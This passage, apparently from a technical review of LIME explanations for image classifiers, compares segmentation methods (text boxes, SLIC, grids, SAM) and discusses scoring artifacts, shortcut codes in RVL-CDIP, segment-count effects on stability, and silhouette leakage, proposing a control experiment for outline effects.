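Text boxes on their own had the best insertion and deletion scores. Quickshift also had a good (low) deletion score, even though its insertion score was very poor and its rankings varied widely between runs. A likely reason is that blacking out almost any part of the page changes this ResNet-50's prediction, as it did for the ImageNet version in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. If so, the low deletion scores are weak evidence for any of the segmentations.

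The scores also depend on how the blank paper is treated. Adding one segment for everything outside the text boxes, without changing the boxes, lowered the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised the deletion score from 0.031 to 0.359. With text boxes only, LIME probably never removes the paper around them, so the insertion test starts from black boxes on a white page instead of the completely black page it starts from with SLIC or a grid. The insertion score of 0.764 is therefore not directly comparable with the SLIC and grid scores.

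#### The identification codes

Many RVL-CDIP documents carry an identification code specific to their category. Earlier studies found that classifiers often use these codes as a shortcut and lose accuracy when the codes are obscured. One study estimated that the codes affect 25 to 50 per cent of predictions and found that standard LIME did not reveal this.

Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 images by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC segments, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, and its lowest was 71. They explain that SLIC merges the small code with the blank paper around it, which dilutes its score.

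This is good evidence that text boxes can expose a shortcut that superpixels hide. However, the comparison includes only pages on which the code ranked first with text boxes, so it would miss any pages on which SLIC did better. A direct check would be to replace the code with one from another category and keep the rest of the page the same. If the prediction changed to the new code's category, the high rank would be justified.

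### Better segments or just fewer?

The 4 × 4 grid was the most consistent partition, although its lines can cut through words and tables. Its surrogate model also fitted almost as well as the one for text boxes. The grid has only 16 segments, and Telnoff and colleagues found that consistency fell as the number of segments rose. Partitions with few segments also needed fewer copies to give stable explanations.

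A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the true coefficients vary between segments with variance $V$, and sampling adds independent noise with variance $N$ in each run. The correlation between two runs is then

$$r = \frac{V}{V+N}.$$

If the grid's consistency of 0.975 is treated as an ordinary correlation, $V$ is 39 times $N$. Cutting every square into four parts with equal shares of its evidence would reduce each coefficient to a quarter of its value, and therefore $V$ to a sixteenth, while $N$ would stay about the same if there are plenty of copies. The ratio would drop to 2.4 and the correlation to 0.71, below SLIC's 0.792. Having 64 segments instead of 16 could therefore account for a difference of this size, even if the segments matched the page equally well.

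The results for DSEG-LIME agree with this. When Knab and colleagues matched the number of segments, stability hardly differed between SAM and the classical algorithms. Over 16 runs with EfficientNetB4, the coefficients had an average standard deviation of 0.010 with SAM and 0.011 to 0.012 with the classical algorithms. For ResNet-101, SAM was slightly worse, at 0.021 compared with 0.018 to 0.019.

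In another comparison, Knab and colleagues did not match the number of segments. On average, 2.6 SAM segments changed sign between runs, compared with 31.3 quickshift segments. They attribute the difference to quickshift producing more segments.

Matching the number of segments still leaves differences in area and shape. A stricter control would take the partition from another image of the same size and lay it over the image being explained. The number of segments, their areas and the total boundary length would stay the same, but the boundaries would no longer follow the objects. For documents, one could use the text boxes from another page. If the original partition did better on average over many swaps, the likely reason would be that it fits the content.

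### How much can an outline give away?

To avoid straddling, a segment has to trace the object's outline, but a traced outline also causes mask-shape leakage. DSEG-LIME's mean-colour fill makes leakage more likely. If a gorilla is a single segment, about 128 of the 256 copies contain a dark gorilla-shaped patch.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier's average score for "gorilla" is 0.90 when the animal is visible, 0.50 when it is covered but its silhouette remains, and 0.10 when neither is present. LIME compares the first two scores and gives the animal a coefficient of about 0.40, although its content and outline together raise the score by 0.80. Lindl and colleagues identify a remaining silhouette as one of two situations in which LIME struggles to identify an important segment. The other is a fill that closely resembles the original. In the broken-mask test, Balasubramanian and Feizi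 found that ResNet-50 used the outlines of covered objects.

An outline can carry a lot of information about the class. In *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025) adjusted the outlines of plain shapes on a black background until a network assigned them to a chosen class. Each outline was a sum of simple waves, and a number $K$ set how much detail it could have. With $K$ above 20, they succeeded for more than 96 per cent of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on most of seven networks, and for about 90 per cent on the Swin Transformer. The probability of "ice bear" rose from 1.14 per cent at $K = 5$ to 98.86 per cent at $K = 25$.

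Wang and colleagues optimised these shapes for the networks, so ordinary silhouettes will usually have a weaker effect. But the experiment shows that transformers can also recognise a class from an outline alone, and that detail helps. This is a reason for caution with SAM, because its segments follow objects closely. When Wang and colleagues used their shapes as masks to find important regions, they warned that the shape's own meaning could interfere and recommended a moderate $K$ of 6.

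A single text box has a much simpler outline, but the arrangement of many black boxes could still reveal the layout of an invoice. The deletion score of 0.031 suggests that this arrangement did not preserve the network's original prediction. It may instead have pushed the network towards another category, which would count as a success in the deletion test.

The same uncertainty applies to DSEG-LIME. Of the 100 images, 28 kept their class after the highlighted segments were removed. The silhouette, the background or an overlooked part of the object may have preserved the class in these cases. Among the 72 that changed, some silhouettes may have led the classifier to a different class, as the blackened prairie grouse did.

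None of the three studies tested whether the outlines of removed segments influenced the classifier, but Knab and colleagues acknowledge that replacing segments with a fixed value can bias their preservation and deletion checks. They suggest generating the replacement content instead.

### Cues inside an object or across its edge

Whole-object segments can hide a cue that occupies only part of the object. Knab and colleagues describe a cross between a horse and a zebra, which EfficientNetB4 classified as "zebra" with a probability of 0.17. In the first round, DSEG-LIME highlighted the whole animal, which does not explain why the network preferred "zebra" to "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse). In the second round, it highlighted areas with zebra-like stripes.

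The second round helps only if SAM finds suitable parts. In a picture of a banana, it found none, so both rounds gave the same explanation. Neither would have revealed a bruise or sticker that influenced the classifier. In a picture of a hermit crab on sand, SAM returned the whole image as one segment, so LIME had nothing to compare. SLIC still divided the picture into usable segments.

These examples show that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs. Telnoff and colleagues came closest to a systematic test when they used the identification codes to check whether superpixels hid a small cue. They did not run the same check on their own text boxes, although a box around a whole paragraph could hide a decisive word in the same way.

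Segments that follow whole objects can also split cues that cross an object's edge. A classifier may recognise a boat by its waterline or a perching bird by the way its feet grip a branch. If one segment contains the boat and another the water, removing either destroys the cue. As with the wing's contour, the fill would then determine how LIME divides the credit, and neither score would show that the evidence lay where the two segments met. Such splits are common when the segments outline objects accurately, because every object boundary is then also a segment boundary.

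One remedy would be to make a narrow band along the object's outline its own segment. The band would contain both sides of the outline, so its score could show whether the outline mattered. Removing the band would also create two long mask edges, so the score would need checking with several fills.

### A control for the outline

The broken-mask test uncovers the object when it breaks up the outline, so it cannot measure the leak by itself. A cleaner control leaves out the object altogether:

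1. Collect pictures that do not contain the object, such as the background-only pictures made by Xiao and colleagues.
2. Paint the empty silhouette of an object from the class onto each one, using the same fill as the explanation.
3. On the same pictures, paint silhouettes from many other classes instead, with the same colour, area and position and a similar edge length.
4. Compare the average scores for the class:

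$$\text{leak} = \mathbb{E}[f_c(\text{own silhouette})] - \mathbb{E}[f_c(\text{other silhouettes})].$$

Neither set of pictures contains the object, and both have the same amount of fill, so the difference in scores should come mainly from the shape. Suppose the average score for "bird" is 0.23 with bird silhouettes and 0.05 with the others, a leak of 0.18. If covering a real bird along its outline lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.40, occlusion gives the bird an importance of 0.50. Adding the leak gives a more accurate value, near 0.68, if the outline has the same effect in both settings. A negative leak would mean that the silhouette lowers the class score, so occlusion would exaggerate the bird's importance.

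The control should use every fill under consideration, because a dark silhouette may suggest a gorilla while a white one does not. Results should also be reported for each class, since averaging over many classes with uninformative outlines could obscure a strong leak for sunglasses.

Xiao and colleagues made two datasets, one with the object blackened along its outline and one with the whole rectangle around it blackened. The rectangle removes more of the background, and its size can still give away information. A network they trained only on objects against black backgrounds reached about 23 per cent accuracy on background-only pictures, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. They think it partly exploited the visible size of the rectangle. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that a rectangle may itself resemble a class such as "crate".

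For a new dataset, one could estimate what Rong and colleagues call mask information by training a separate network on the segment outlines alone. If this network does no better than guessing, leakage is unlikely to be a serious problem. Otherwise, the silhouette test is still necessary.
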